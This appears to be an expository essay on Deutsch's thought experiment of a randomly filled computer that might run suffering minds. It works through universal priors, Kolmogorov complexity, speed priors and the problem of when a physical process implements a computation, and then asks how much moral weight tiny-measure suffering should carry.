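# Minds in random computations: their probability under universal priors and the moral weight of tiny-measure suffering

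## Deutsch's randomised computer and the terms of the question

A computer program is a pattern of zeros and ones in memory, and a source of random zeros and ones can in principle produce any such pattern. If minds can run as programs, a machine with random contents has some chance, however small, of running a mind that nobody wrote, and that mind may be in pain. An *accidental mind* is one that arises from a computation or physical fluctuation that nobody designed or selected to contain a mind. We can use probability theory and the theory of computation to study how probable accidental minds are, but we need ethics and decision theory to judge how much weight, if any, a very improbable harm should have in a decision.

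The physicist David Deutsch (2011) raised both matters in a single paragraph of *The Beginning of Infinity*, a book for general readers about how knowledge grows. The paragraph is in the last chapter, "The Beginning", among several puzzles about how to count copies of people.

### The thought experiment

Deutsch imagines a quantum randomiser setting each bit of a powerful computer's memory to 0 or 1, with equal weight on the two values. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own history, so every possible content of the memory exists in some history. These contents include every artificial intelligence program that fits into the memory, in every state it can be in. Some of these programs, Deutsch writes, are fairly accurate versions of the reader, living in a crude virtual reality. Others are people in every possible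 state of suffering. When somebody switches the computer on, all the programs run at once in their different histories.

Deutsch asks whether this is wrong and offers three possible answers. It might be the worst crime ever committed. It might be "merely inadvisable", because the histories that contain suffering have a very tiny combined measure. Or it might be "innocent and trivial". He then moves on to another puzzle without choosing an answer or explaining how to decide between them.

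### An eight-bit version

A bit is a piece of stored information with two possible values, such as whether a light switch is on or off. A randomiser for bits is simple. Microsoft's *Exercise* on building a quantum random bit generator uses a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit. The program prepares the qubit so that a measurement is equally likely to give 0 or 1, measures it, and returns the result.

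Running that program eight times fills an eight-bit memory, which has 2^8 = 256 possible contents, each with a chance of 1/256. The orderly-looking 11111111 is therefore as likely as the haphazard-looking 01101001.

Some kinds of content are more likely than others, even though all single contents are equally likely. In an eight-bit memory, one content consists entirely of ones, 16 begin with 1111, and 70 contain exactly four ones, so these kinds have chances of 1/256, 1/16 and about 27%. "A suffering mind" is also a kind of content. Its chance depends on how many contents fit the description, which the equal weighting of single contents does not determine. Each bit that a description fixes halves the chance. Beginning with 1111 fixes four bits, so its chance is 1/16 whether the memory has eight bits or eight billion.

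A program is a content that a machine reads as instructions. For example, a toy machine might take the first four bits as a command and the last four as a number, with 0001 as the command "display". The content 00010101 then makes the machine display 5, which is 0101 in binary. A different machine might treat the same eight bits as a letter, or do nothing with them. Whether a content is a program therefore depends on the machine, and so does the share of contents that are minds.

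Most of the discussion concerns universal machines, which can run any program if they have enough memory and time. A laptop is universal apart from its finite memory. With the right program, it can imitate a simple pocket calculator, which is not universal because it only adds and multiplies. Alan Turing founded the theory of such machines in 1936, and Deutsch concludes from it that a universal computer is also a universal simulator.

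### What Deutsch assumes

The many-worlds interpretation goes back to Hugh Everett, who noted in 1957 that if quantum mechanics is a universal theory, it should apply to particle detectors as well as to particles (Physics World, *The flawed multiverse*). On the resulting view, a quantum state that evolves deterministically can represent the whole universe (Finkelstein 2009, *Has the Born rule been proven?*). That evolution does not reduce the outcomes to a single one.

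An experiment with photons helps explain why people find this attractive. Philosophy Now describes a setup with two paths and two detectors in which every photon arrives at one detector and none at the other. Blocking either path makes the two detectors register equal numbers. In many-worlds language, a photon on one path has a twin on the other path in a neighbouring universe, and the twins interfere. Other formulations of quantum theory predict the same counts, however, so the experiment does not establish that the twins exist. In a review of *The Beginning of Infinity* that shares the book's title, Barnum (2012) objects to Deutsch's claim that the multiverse follows simply from accepting the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum motion. Barnum urges more caution because quantum theory has several formulations and appears to conflict with general relativity.

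Histories in this picture can have different weights. In quantum mechanics, each history has a number called its amplitude, and its branch weight is the squared size of that amplitude. A fair quantum bit has an amplitude of 1/√2 for each value, so each value has a branch weight of 1/2. Eight fair bits yield 256 kinds of history, each with a weight of 1/256. A biased bit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 also has two outcomes, but their weights are 0.36 and 0.64.

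The Born rule treats these squared amplitudes as probabilities. It agrees very well with observation, but Finkelstein calls justifying its values, and even their meaning, a major challenge for many-worlds. If every possible outcome happens, it is not obvious what a probability is a probability of. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Price (2008) distinguishes critics' complaint that many-worlds cannot make sense of probability at all from their complaint that it cannot explain why probability should follow the Born rule. Deutsch has tried to answer both with a many-worlds version of Leonard Savage's theory of rational decision. He argues that, under reasonable assumptions, a rational agent who believes in many worlds must bet at the Born rule's odds.

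That dispute bears on the randomised computer because the answer "merely inadvisable" uses branch weight to treat a harm as smaller. Even if Deutsch's derivation succeeded completely, it would establish how a person at the switch should bet, but not that people who suffer in a low-weight history matter less than those who suffer in a high-weight one.

The thought experiment also depends on minds being programs. Deutsch holds that, because of universality, a computer simulation of a person must be a person. He adds that a recording of the simulation cannot be one, although he thinks nobody yet understands the difference between the two. On this view, the moral question arises when the computer runs the contents of its memory, not when it only stores them.

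A weak point of the argument is that it requires programs that suffer. Suffering involves qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as what blue looks like, and Deutsch admits that we do not know what qualia are. He tentatively assumes that consciousness cannot be separated from general intelligence, because he knows of no plausible argument that it can. Someone who thinks a program could reason like a person and feel nothing can accept the rest of the argument and still consider the switch harmless.

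Finally, the memory must be large enough. Turing estimated in 1950 that a program able to pass for human in conversation would need no more than about 100 megabytes, including all its data. Deutsch notes that his own laptop has over a thousand times that. He is sure that present-day computers can hold a person, though not a realistic environment for one. This is a conviction rather than a measurement, since by his own account nobody knew how to write such a program. The argument depends little on the figure, because anyone who doubts it can imagine a bigger computer. One hundred megabytes is 800 million bits, and at that size any particular memory content, whether gibberish or a mind, has a chance of one in a number about 241 million digits long.

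### The same question in one world

The question remains even if many-worlds is false. Suppose thrown coins, or a circuit that amplifies electrical noise, replaced the quantum randomiser, and only one outcome ever happened. The memory would almost certainly hold gibberish, but there would be a tiny probability that it held a suffering mind, so whoever pressed the switch would risk creating one.

People usually compare risks by expected value, which is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If two of the eight-bit memory's 256 possible contents do harm when they run, one causing 100 units and the other 28, the expected harm is (100 + 28)/256, or half a unit. The many-worlds version gives the same result with branch weights in place of probabilities. So a person who uses branch weights as probabilities and goes by expected value has an equally strong reason to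 leave the switch alone in both versions.

The versions do differ in who exists. In many-worlds the victims are certain to exist, though in histories of small weight, while in a single world there will almost certainly be no victim. "The worst crime ever committed" is a natural description of the first situation but a strange one of the second, where the charge would be recklessness at most.

Deutsch points out in the same chapter that, on current cosmological models, space is infinite and everything physically possible exists somewhere in it, including watches that came together by chance. If so, suffering programs presumably run on some distant randomised computers even if the many-worlds interpretation is false. Quantum theory gives each history a weight, but Deutsch says nobody knows how to define probabilities over an infinite set of places.

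### Measure and moral weight

Writers on this subject use the word "measure" for several different quantities, and some of their disagreements come from passing between them without notice.

Physics determines the branch weight of a quantum history, while the share of memory contents comes from counting bit patterns. The two agree when the randomiser is fair, which is why Deutsch specifies a fair one. They differ for the biased bits described above. The content 11111111 is one of 256 patterns, a share of about 0.004, but the histories that contain it have a branch weight of 0.64^8, or about 0.028, which is about seven times as much.

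The universal prior is a distribution over the outputs of a universal machine that receives random bits as its program, and it favours outputs that a short program can produce. For example, a string of one million ones has a share of 2^-1,000,000 as the content of a million-bit memory, the same as any other string of that length. But if a 200-bit program can print it, the universal prior gives it a probability of roughly 2^-200 or more. The two quantities are still related, because Deutsch's computer runs its random contents as a program.

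Moral weight is how much a being's suffering should count in a decision, which is different from all of these. It may follow one of the measures, but calculating a measure can't settle whether it does. An example that Deutsch uses for another purpose shows the difference. Suppose that space has layers, like puff pastry, with identical contents in every layer, and that London has a million layers while Oxford has one. A traveller who often goes between the two wakes in the dark and forgets which city he is in. A million times as many instances of him wake in London as in Oxford, but Deutsch thinks this is no reason to bet on London, because one should count histories, which quantum theory weighs by measure, rather than instances. This is advice about belief and betting, and it leaves open whether a headache in London would be one headache or a million.

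### The premises of the argument

The case against pressing the switch, in its most common form, has five premises:

1. Some possible contents of the memory are minds that suffer when the machine runs.
2. These contents make up a share *p* of all the contents.
3. The suffering in them has an average size *S*.
4. Measure multiplies value, so that suffering of size *S* at measure *p* counts as *p* × *S*.
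5. One should act on the product, and weigh it against whatever the switch is good for.

For a memory of *n* fair bits, *p* × *S* is the expected suffering, which is the total suffering across all 2^*n* possible contents divided by 2^*n*. In the eight-bit sum above, *p* = 2/256 and *S* = 64.

The first three premises concern what is in the memory. A sceptic about conscious programs denies that anything in it suffers, and therefore answers "innocent". Others accept that some programs are conscious but argue about the numbers. The amount of suffering also depends on how one counts copies. Deutsch asks whether two identical instances of a quale are one, and knows of no good answer. If they are one, simulating past suffering would be no more immoral than reading a book about it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues, on ethical and epistemological grounds, that two brains in identical states have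 two experiences. If he is right, a random program that duplicates somebody's pain adds to the total suffering.

Multiplying suffering by its measure is an ethical premise, and those who call the switch the worst crime ever have to reject it unless they think *S* is large enough to offset *p*. If *p* were 2^-100, *S* would have to be about 10^30 units for the product to equal one unit. Those who accept the premise would naturally call the switch "merely inadvisable" whenever the product is small but above zero.

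The last premise is a decision rule, and a person can reject it while accepting all the others. Some people would treat any probability below a certain threshold as zero, which makes flipping the switch permissible however much suffering the contents hold. Others would still multiply the probability by the size of the harm, even where a minute probability of an immense harm outweighs every ordinary consideration.

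## How a universal prior assigns measure to programs

The case against pressing the switch depends on *p*, the share of memory contents that run a suffering mind. Nobody can find *p* by inspecting the contents one at a time, because even a 1,000-bit memory has far more possible contents than the observable universe has atoms. Algorithmic information theory offers a shortcut by relating the chance that random bits produce something to the length of the shortest program that produces it.

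Ray Solomonoff published the basic ideas in a November 1960 report. According to the memorial article *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he wanted to overcome serious problems in applying Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The rule needs starting probabilities, called priors, and Solomonoff's theory supplies them.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits *x*, or K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine U output *x* and stop:

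K(*x*) = min { |*p*| : U(*p*) = *x* }

Here |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits. The string of one million ones therefore has a low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million, because there are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits but fewer than 2^999,990 programs that are more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

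A running mind can also be represented as a string by writing its successive states in binary. Leuenberger (2017) treats minds this way in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* and asks how likely a random program is to output a given sequence of brain states. Leuenberger concedes that almost all random programs output strings with nothing mind-like about them.

### Programs that mark their own end

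A machine that receives an endless stream of random bits needs a way to determine where its program ends. Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, describes a machine that requests its input one bit at a time. The bits it has requested by the time it stops requesting more are its program. Such a program is *self-delimiting* because it carries information about its own length. No program can therefore be the beginning of another. If 101 is a complete program, the machine never requests a fourth bit, so 1011 is not a program.

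If a toy machine's only programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, a random stream of bits begins with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with each of the other two an eighth of the time. These probabilities add up to one. The sum of 2^-|*p*| over any set of self-delimiting programs is at most one (the Kraft inequality), because no stream can begin with two different programs from the set. If every string of bits counted as a program, the two one-bit programs would add one to the sum, and the four two-bit programs would add another one.

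### The universal prior and the coding theorem

The universal prior comes in two versions. The first, m(*x*), is the chance that the machine outputs *x* and then halts when its input is random. Each program that does this contributes 2 to the power of minus its length:

m(*x*) = sum of 2^-|*p*| over all programs *p* with U(*p*) = *x*

The second version, M(*x*), suits processes that carry on, as a mind does. It is the probability that the output begins with *x* when uniformly random bits fill the input tape, as *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) puts it. As a formula, it is

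M(*x*) = sum of 2^-|*p*| over all minimal programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

A program is minimal for *x* if the machine prints *x* after reading all of the program and no more. Without this condition, we would count a program again for every string of unused bits that could follow it. Some programs print *x* and then nothing more, so M(*x*) can be larger than M(*x*0) + M(*x*1). This makes M a semimeasure, whose values may add up to less than one.

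Suppose exactly three programs output *x* and halt, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. Then K(*x*) = 3 and m(*x*) = 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. The shortest program contributes two thirds of the total, so 2^-K(*x*) = 1/8 is a fair approximation to m(*x*).

According to the coding theorem, this approximation never goes badly wrong. For every string,

2^-K(*x*) ≤ m(*x*) ≤ 2^(-K(*x*) + *c*)

where *c* depends on the machine but not on *x*. The lower bound is immediate, because the shortest program contributes 2^-K(*x*) by itself. The upper bound, which Levin proved, is less obvious. A string might have no short program but a vast number of long ones. For example, 2^20 programs of 120 bits each would give it a probability of 2^-100. The theorem implies that such a string must also have a program of roughly 100 bits. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) calls this connection between probability and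 complexity "miraculous".

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, explain the idea behind the upper bound for machines simple enough that every input can be run. A program lists all the outputs with their probabilities, then assigns each output a code word of about 1 − log2 P(*x*) bits, so more probable outputs get shorter words. An output with probability 2^-100 gets a word of 101 bits. That word, together with the fixed program that decodes it, is a program for the output. The proof for universal machines takes more care because no program can compute the complete list.

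### From random memory to complexity

We can now connect this theory with Deutsch's randomised computer. Suppose that the computer has *N* bits of memory and starts reading at a fixed address. Let *p* be a self-delimiting program of *k* bits that runs a particular mind. Any memory content that begins with *p* runs that mind, whatever the other *N* − *k* bits are. There are 2^(*N*−*k*) such contents out of 2^*N*, and the share is

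2^(*N*−*k*) / 2^*N* = 2^-*k*

With *N* = 1,000 and *k* = 100, the 900 bits after the program can take any value. About 8.5 × 10^270 of the 1.07 × 10^301 possible contents therefore run the mind, a share of 2^-100, or 8 × 10^-31. A mind whose program fills all 1,000 bits runs in only one of the possible contents. The mind with the 100-bit program has 2^900 times that share, even though the randomiser gives every content the same weight.

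If several programs run the same mind, we can add their shares, because no memory content can begin with two different self-delimiting programs. The total is the sum of 2^-|*p*| over all of these programs that fit into the memory, and it approaches the universal prior as the memory grows. Weighting all memory contents equally therefore gives a complexity-weighted measure on what they compute. A program further along in the memory also counts, but the machine needs an instruction to jump there, and its bits add to *k*.

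This concerns one particular mind, but the moral question concerns all the suffering minds together. Suppose a 100-bit program reads the next 50 bits as settings for a character's memories and temperament. Each of the 2^50 characters has a share of 2^-150, but together they have 2^-100. Dingle and colleagues make the same point about outputs in general. A given simple output is more likely than a given complex one, but complex outputs may be more likely as a group because there are so many of them.

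### What small machines output

The theorems leave the constants open, which raises the question of whether actual machines with random programs favour simple outputs. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues, 2012) looked at every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. Such a machine has a tape of zeros and ones, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a table that gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state for each combination of state and symbol. The table has ten entries with 22 possible values each, so there are 22^10, or about 2.66 × 10^13, different tables. Picking one at random takes about 45 random bits, which makes this a small version of Deutsch's thought experiment.

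The researchers started each machine on a blank tape and stopped it after 500 steps. They used symmetries to skip seven of every eleven tables, and running the rest took 18 days on 25 processors. About 42% of the tables they had to consider contained no instruction to halt. They recorded how often each string appeared among the machines that halted.

The machines produced 99,608 different strings, up to 49 bits long. Coin tosses would produce all 128 seven-bit strings equally often, but the machines produced 0000000 and 1111111 most often, with the alternating strings 0101010 and 1010101 also near the top. Irregular strings such as 0001011 were the least common. The coding theorem converts these frequencies into estimates of complexity. The string 1011 had a frequency of 0.0033, which corresponds to about 8 bits, and its repetition 10111011 had a frequency of 4.6 × 10^-7, or about 21 bits.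 An estimate of 21 bits for an eight-bit string shows how much the theorem's additive constant matters for short strings.

The 500-step limit was a guess, because in 2012 nobody knew how long a five-state machine could run before halting. To check it, the researchers let 12.3 billion machines run for up to 5,000 steps, and only 50 halted after step 500. They then fitted a curve to the running times and estimated the proportion of late halters at about 6 × 10^-173. That estimate can't be right, because the 50 observed late halters alone make up about 4 × 10^-9 of the sample. An error of that size would barely change the frequencies of common strings, but it could distort those of the rarest strings, which were only about 10^-9.

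The results also agreed closely with an earlier count for four-state machines, which explained 99.23% of the variation in the five-state frequencies for strings of three to eight bits. But both counts used machines of the same design, so we can learn little from their agreement about how much the design matters. Larger counts are hard to obtain because six states give about 3,600 times as many tables. *Tighter Bounds for Algorithmic Complexity Estimation Using a Reusable Code-Based Block Decomposition* (2026) still names the five-state tables as the most notable case and says that six states need partial enumeration or sampling.

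A recent count on a different machine design found a bias unrelated to simplicity. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a small machine with an instruction set of five. The machine's tape starts full of zeros, so a program needs an instruction to produce a one but not to produce a zero. The first output bit was 1 with probability only 0.278. Because 000 is not simpler than 111 in any sense that matters for their benchmark, Ozelim and Zenil removed the bias by treating zeros and ones symmetrically.

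Dingle and colleagues tested systems that are not universal machines at all. They derived an upper bound on the probability of an output,

P(*x*) ≲ 2^(-*a*K̃(*x*) - *b*)

where K̃ is an approximate complexity, which they mostly estimated with a compression algorithm, and *a* and *b* depend on the system. They then fed random inputs into models of RNA folding, a circadian clock, a financial trading strategy and plant growth. Simple outputs dominated in all four. In the RNA model, fewer than 0.1% of the possible folded shapes took up half of all sequences of 55 letters, and in the plant model 3% of the shapes took up half of the inputs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, a paper from 2025, lists further cases, including protein structures and deep neural networks.

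In one of their tests, a map built from a random 32 × 32 matrix strongly favoured a few outputs, but not the simple ones. When the researchers used a matrix with a short description instead, the bias towards simplicity returned. The bound assumes that the rule linking inputs to outputs is much simpler than the outputs, and a random matrix violates this assumption. A computer satisfies the assumption for a given mind only if its design takes far fewer bits to describe than the mind does.

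The bound is also only an upper limit on probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* adds that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, which limits the total probability of such outputs.

### Which machine?

Everything so far depends on the choice of universal machine, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant *c* such that the complexity of any string on U differs from its complexity on V by less than *c*. This is because each machine can run any program written for the other if it first reads a translator, much as a laptop runs old console games through an emulator. The translator adds its own length to the program.

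For many purposes the constant matters little. If a program has a million bits and the translator has 1,000, the complexity rises by at most 0.1%. But each extra bit halves the measure, so 1,000 extra bits can divide a mind's measure by 2^1,000, or about 10^301. Anyone who weights suffering by measure therefore faces a very large uncertainty.

The theorem also places no limit on the size of *c*. A machine could run one particular mind in agony whenever its first input bit is 0, and pass the rest of the input to an ordinary universal machine whenever the first bit is 1. This machine is universal, because any program for the ordinary machine runs on it with a 1 added to the front, yet the mind in agony has a measure of at least one half. Another universal machine might do nothing unless its first 1,000 bits are all zeros, and then run the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. On that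 machine, every mind has 2^-1,000 of its ordinary measure.

Hal Finney, a contributor to an early mailing list about theories of all possible universes, saw this as a serious difficulty. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005), he pointed out that one machine may give object A more measure than B, while another reverses the order. If one machine makes heads more likely than tails and another makes tails more likely, they cannot both match what we observe. Finney hoped that one machine would turn out to be the natural choice, but admitted this was relatively unlikely.

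Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that someone whose first predictions are poor because of an awkward machine will catch up with better forecasters after enough data. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) cites a result of this kind, in which the total expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the true probabilities by an amount that grows only with the square root of the latter's loss. The amount of data needed depends on the constant, though, and a person may not live long enough to collect it. More importantly, the reply concerns prediction. When measure is used to weight suffering, there are no observations to correct a bad choice of machine.

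Another reply restricts the choice to simple machines, whose translators for each other are short. This risks being circular, because the theory was supposed to define simplicity, and a machine is simple only relative to some other machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) accepts that "small" has no mathematical definition for such constants but argues that scientists understand the idea well enough in practice. That seems reasonable for comparing physical theories, where everyone uses similar programming languages, but it helps less with measures that differ by a factor of 2^1,000.

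A third reply treats the choice of machine as an ethical one, so calling a world simpler just means caring about it more. This would make measure a moral weight by definition, which assumes the premise people dispute in the case of Deutsch's switch.

These replies aren't needed for Deutsch's computer, because the machine is a given physical computer whose processor determines which contents run which programs. The choice of machine becomes arbitrary again when people apply the universal prior to reality as a whole, as UDASSA does in treating one's present observer-moment as a draw from that prior.

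A real processor is nevertheless an awkward universal machine. One security technique encrypts each program's instructions, so that code injected by an attacker turns into gibberish when the processor decrypts it. *Execution Integrity with In-Place Encryption* reports that, in practice, the processor then meets an illegal sequence of instructions and the program crashes. Most random memories would presumably crash too. The formula 2^-*k* still holds, because a memory that begins with the right *k* bits runs the mind however many others crash. But using a real processor changes *k*, because ordinary machine code is wordy, and every bit it adds to the shortest program for a mind halves that program's share.

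### Uncomputability and the preference for short programs

A second well-known objection is that nobody can calculate the universal prior. To find K(*x*), one would try all programs in order of length. Some run indefinitely without output, and Turing proved that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. A short program that has printed nothing for a million years might still print *x*, and it would then account for most of the measure of *x*.

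The usual reply is that the prior is an ideal that one can approach from below. As more programs finish, the running total for *x* rises towards its true value, although one never knows how far away it still is. The objection is weaker still for a finite computer. A machine with *N* bits of storage, including its processor, has at most 2^*N* states. If it receives no input, it must stop or start to repeat itself within 2^*N* steps. The share of contents that output a given string is therefore computable in principle, even if the calculation would take too long to carry out.

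Part of the reason for giving short programs more probability is that probabilities must sum to 1. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and there are infinitely many programs, so any distribution must give very little probability to almost all of them. But this still allows a prior that rises with length up to a billion bits and falls only afterwards, so it does not establish the rule that each extra bit halves the probability. As a general theory of what to believe, the universal prior needs some further defence of that rule. In Deutsch's case, the rule follows from the randomiser's equal weights.

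### Programs that run for a long time

The universal prior does not depend on running time, and short programs can run for a very long time. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest-running five-state Turing machine that eventually halts takes 47,176,870 steps. That machine's table can be specified in about 45 bits.

Schmidhuber proposed the speed prior as an alternative. He starts with a method that computes everything computable by running all programs in phases. In phase *i*, each program *p* of length |*p*| up to *i* bits gets 2^(*i*−|*p*|) steps. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the weight. Everything that this method cannot compute within time *t* then has a total probability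 inversely proportional to *t*.

He also describes a way to sample from the speed prior with a coin. The sampler tosses the coin until it lands heads and, if that takes *i* tosses, allows the machine 2^*i* steps, so a running time twice as long is half as likely. Whenever the machine needs another program bit, the sampler tosses the coin to supply it and halves the remaining time.

Filan and colleagues define a close relative of this prior with a simpler formula. Each program contributes 2^-|*p*| / *t*, where *t* is the number of steps it takes to output the string. They show that Schmidhuber's original version is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to contributions of 2^(-2|*p*|) / *t*, which penalise length twice. Both versions are computable, unlike the universal prior, but neither can be computed in time polynomial in the string's length.

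The choice between the versions can change which program gets more weight. Suppose a 100-bit program runs a certain mind after 2^60 steps, and a 140-bit program runs it after 2^10. The universal prior gives the first program 2^40 times as much weight as the second. Filan and colleagues' prior gives them 2^-160 and 2^-150, so the longer but faster program gets 1,024 times as much weight. Schmidhuber's version gives them 2^-260 and 2^-290, so the shorter, slower program again gets more.

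Schmidhuber suggests that our universe may have been drawn from the speed prior, on the assumption that whoever or whatever computed it had limited resources. This has testable consequences. For example, radioactive decay could not be truly random and would have to follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program generates. Someone who sees no reason to think that anybody computed the universe with limited resources has little reason to adopt the prior.

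Deutsch's computer applies no such discount. A history in which a slow program runs keeps its full branch weight for as long as the power stays on. Since the power will not stay on forever, the right correction is a cut-off on running time. A machine that performs a billion steps per second completes about 2^46 steps in a day. The 100-bit program above would need more than 36 years to reach its mind, whereas the 140-bit program would need about a microsecond. If somebody switches the computer off after a day, only the longer program contributes, and the mind's share is 2^-140 instead of 2^-100, about a trillion times smaller. The same limit excludes very short programs that would simulate a whole universe from simple laws until minds evolved in it.

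## When a physical process counts as running a mind

A random memory has a 2^-100 chance of beginning with a particular 100-bit program. Treating that as the chance of a mind also requires someone to judge that the machine's changing voltages amount to a mind, and nothing in the voltages specifies what they represent. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, gives the example of a circuit that turns the inputs 0001 and 0001 into the output 0010. In ordinary binary, it adds 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, the same circuit turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if we instead swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13.

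To count accidental minds, we therefore need a rule for when a physical process implements a computation. If the rule allows any interpretation of the voltages, every memory content runs every mind, and *p* equals one. A rule that allows only the interpretation the engineers intended would exclude a random program that computes a mind in some unusual code.

### The rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object implements every finite automaton, which is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. For example, an automaton might go from state A to state B and back to A. Over three seconds, a rock passes through three slightly different physical states, r1, r2 and r3, because its atoms keep moving and its surroundings keep disturbing them. If we count r1 and r3 as A and r2 as B, the rock has gone through A, B and A, so it has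 run the automaton.

The method works for computations of any length. If a minute of agony is a sequence of a trillion computational states, we can cut the rock's minute into a trillion physical states and pair off the two lists in order. If we instead pair the same physical states with the states of a minute of bliss, the rock counts as running that. John Searle similarly argued that a wall's molecules move in so many ways that some pattern among them matches the word processor WordStar.

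Inspired by Searle's example, Tomasik describes a version in which each part of the computation has its own physical part. Five numbers describe a Turing machine that uses three squares of tape at any moment: the contents of the three squares, the internal state and the position of the head. Five gas molecules can stand for these numbers. A table lists what each molecule's position means at each moment. For example, molecule three at one exact point means a 0 on the third square. The writer Paul Almond suggested that a single electron could stand for a whole algorithm. Tomasik doubts this, because an implementation usually needs a separate physical state for each computational state.

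The argument threatens functionalism, the view that having a mind means carrying out the right computation. If every mapping is legitimate, Deutsch's computer and the desk under it both run every suffering mind, even before the computer is switched on.

### Chalmers's reply

David Chalmers replies that Putnam's mapping only describes what the rock happened to do. In a real implementation, the state standing for A must still lead to the state standing for B under slightly different conditions. If a cloud had covered the sun, a computer running the same automaton would have carried on, but the rock would have entered a state to which the mapping assigns no meaning.

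Chalmers also requires that the system would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Tomasik illustrates this with a deliberately absurd program that has two rules: if London is windy, Santa Claus appears in New York, and if London is not windy, the Earth goes round the sun. On a windless day the world does what the program prescribes, but it still does not implement the program, because Santa Claus would not have appeared in New York if London had been windy.

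These conditions still allow some trivial cases. Chalmers noticed that an object containing a reliable clock and a dial implements any automaton that takes no input, since the clock keeps the states in order and the dial's settings supply the sequences that did not occur. He therefore added a condition about combinatorial structure. Each part of a computation, such as a square of a tape, needs its own region of the physical system, and each region has to change in response to the others as the program prescribes. This must hold for all combinations of values, including those that never occur. Three hundred two-valued parts have 2^300 combinations, so a gas or a rock has practically no chance of satisfying the condition by luck.

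One objection to Chalmers's standard concerns the parts of a program that never run. Suppose a program is conscious by this standard when it receives the input X. Tomasik imagines writing X into the code and deleting every branch that X does not trigger. The shortened program performs roughly the same operations as the original but can no longer respond to a different input. On Chalmers's account it should be less conscious, although what happens inside it has changed little. Mark Bishop raises the same worry about a robot, whose experience would depend on whether someone had removed machinery it was never going to use.

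The objection matters for Deutsch's computer, which receives no input after somebody switches it on. Deutsch could not say what separates a simulation of a person from a recording. The ability to respond to other inputs is an obvious candidate for the difference, but the shortened program lies between a simulation and a recording, and a random memory could contain programs with any amount of unused code.

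Reliability is also a matter of degree. A laptop stops computing if it gets hot enough, so we have to decide which changes in conditions a system must withstand. Almost any object passes Chalmers's test for very simple computations. For example, any object reliably implements an automaton that moves from one state to another and stays there, if we count everything before noon as the first state and everything after noon as the second.

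### Where a computation begins and ends

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, finds that even if a system responds correctly to every input, physics does not determine what its states mean, which features count as inputs and outputs, or where the system ends and its environment begins, so we have to decide them ourselves.

In Percy's example, a laptop displays a mathematical question, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and speaks it to a blind user. For the user, the algorithm includes both machines, but someone watching the screen could say that it ends at the laptop. Physical influence does not settle who is right, because influences cross any boundary we might draw. A grandfather clock works by mechanical contact, but nearby electromagnetic fields and specks of dust also move its hands by tiny amounts, which we ignore because we want to know the time.

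For ordinary computing, it is enough to say that the user chooses which computation a system is running. Percy argues that this answer fails for consciousness. A theory of consciousness has to explain the user's own point of view, so relying on that point of view leads to an infinite regress. It would also mean that I could change whether you are conscious by describing you differently. Percy concludes that theories of mind as computation come under pressure to give up one of three attractive claims: that the computation makes a causal difference, that it can run on any suitable material, or that only a modest share of physical systems are conscious. Percy does not think this is fatal, because some complex algorithm might escape the problem, although none examined so far does.

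### Charging for the locator program

We can give every mapping a weight that falls as the mapping gets longer, instead of sorting mappings into legitimate and illegitimate ones. This idea came out of the everything-list, the mailing list Finney contributed to. In a June post, *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) considered how to spread probability over "observer-instants", brief segments of one observer's experience that are now usually called observer-moments. His first suggestion was to write each one as a bit string and weight it by the universal prior.

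Others on the list preferred to count implementations. Mallah (1998), in *Re: hypotheses of everything; measure*, wanted to run all programs and count the conscious computations that each implements, but conceded that implementation is "a nontrivial concept". Dai objected that the count would depend heavily on the computer, for instance on whether it was quantum. In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), a contributor argued that it matters only whether a program runs, not how often or how fast. Dai answered that, if everything exists, every experience would then have the same measure. Equal measure is possible only if there are finitely many experiences, because infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to one.

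Finney later explained how Dai's approach deals with implementation. It has four steps:

1. Describe the observer-moment as a pattern of bits. Finney imagines scanning the brain of a man who is eating chocolate ice cream and listening to Beethoven's Fifth on his thirtieth birthday, then keeping only the activity that makes up the experience.
2. Take a program that generates the whole history of a world in the finest physical detail. At that scale, even a single neuron would be as large as a galaxy.
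3. Find a *locator program*, which takes that history as its input and prints the pattern. It has to contain the place and time of the brain, and the rules for turning tiny physical changes into nerve signals.
4. Add the lengths of the two programs, and halve the weight for every bit.

The measure that a world contributes to an observer-moment is then about

2^-(K(world) + K(locator))

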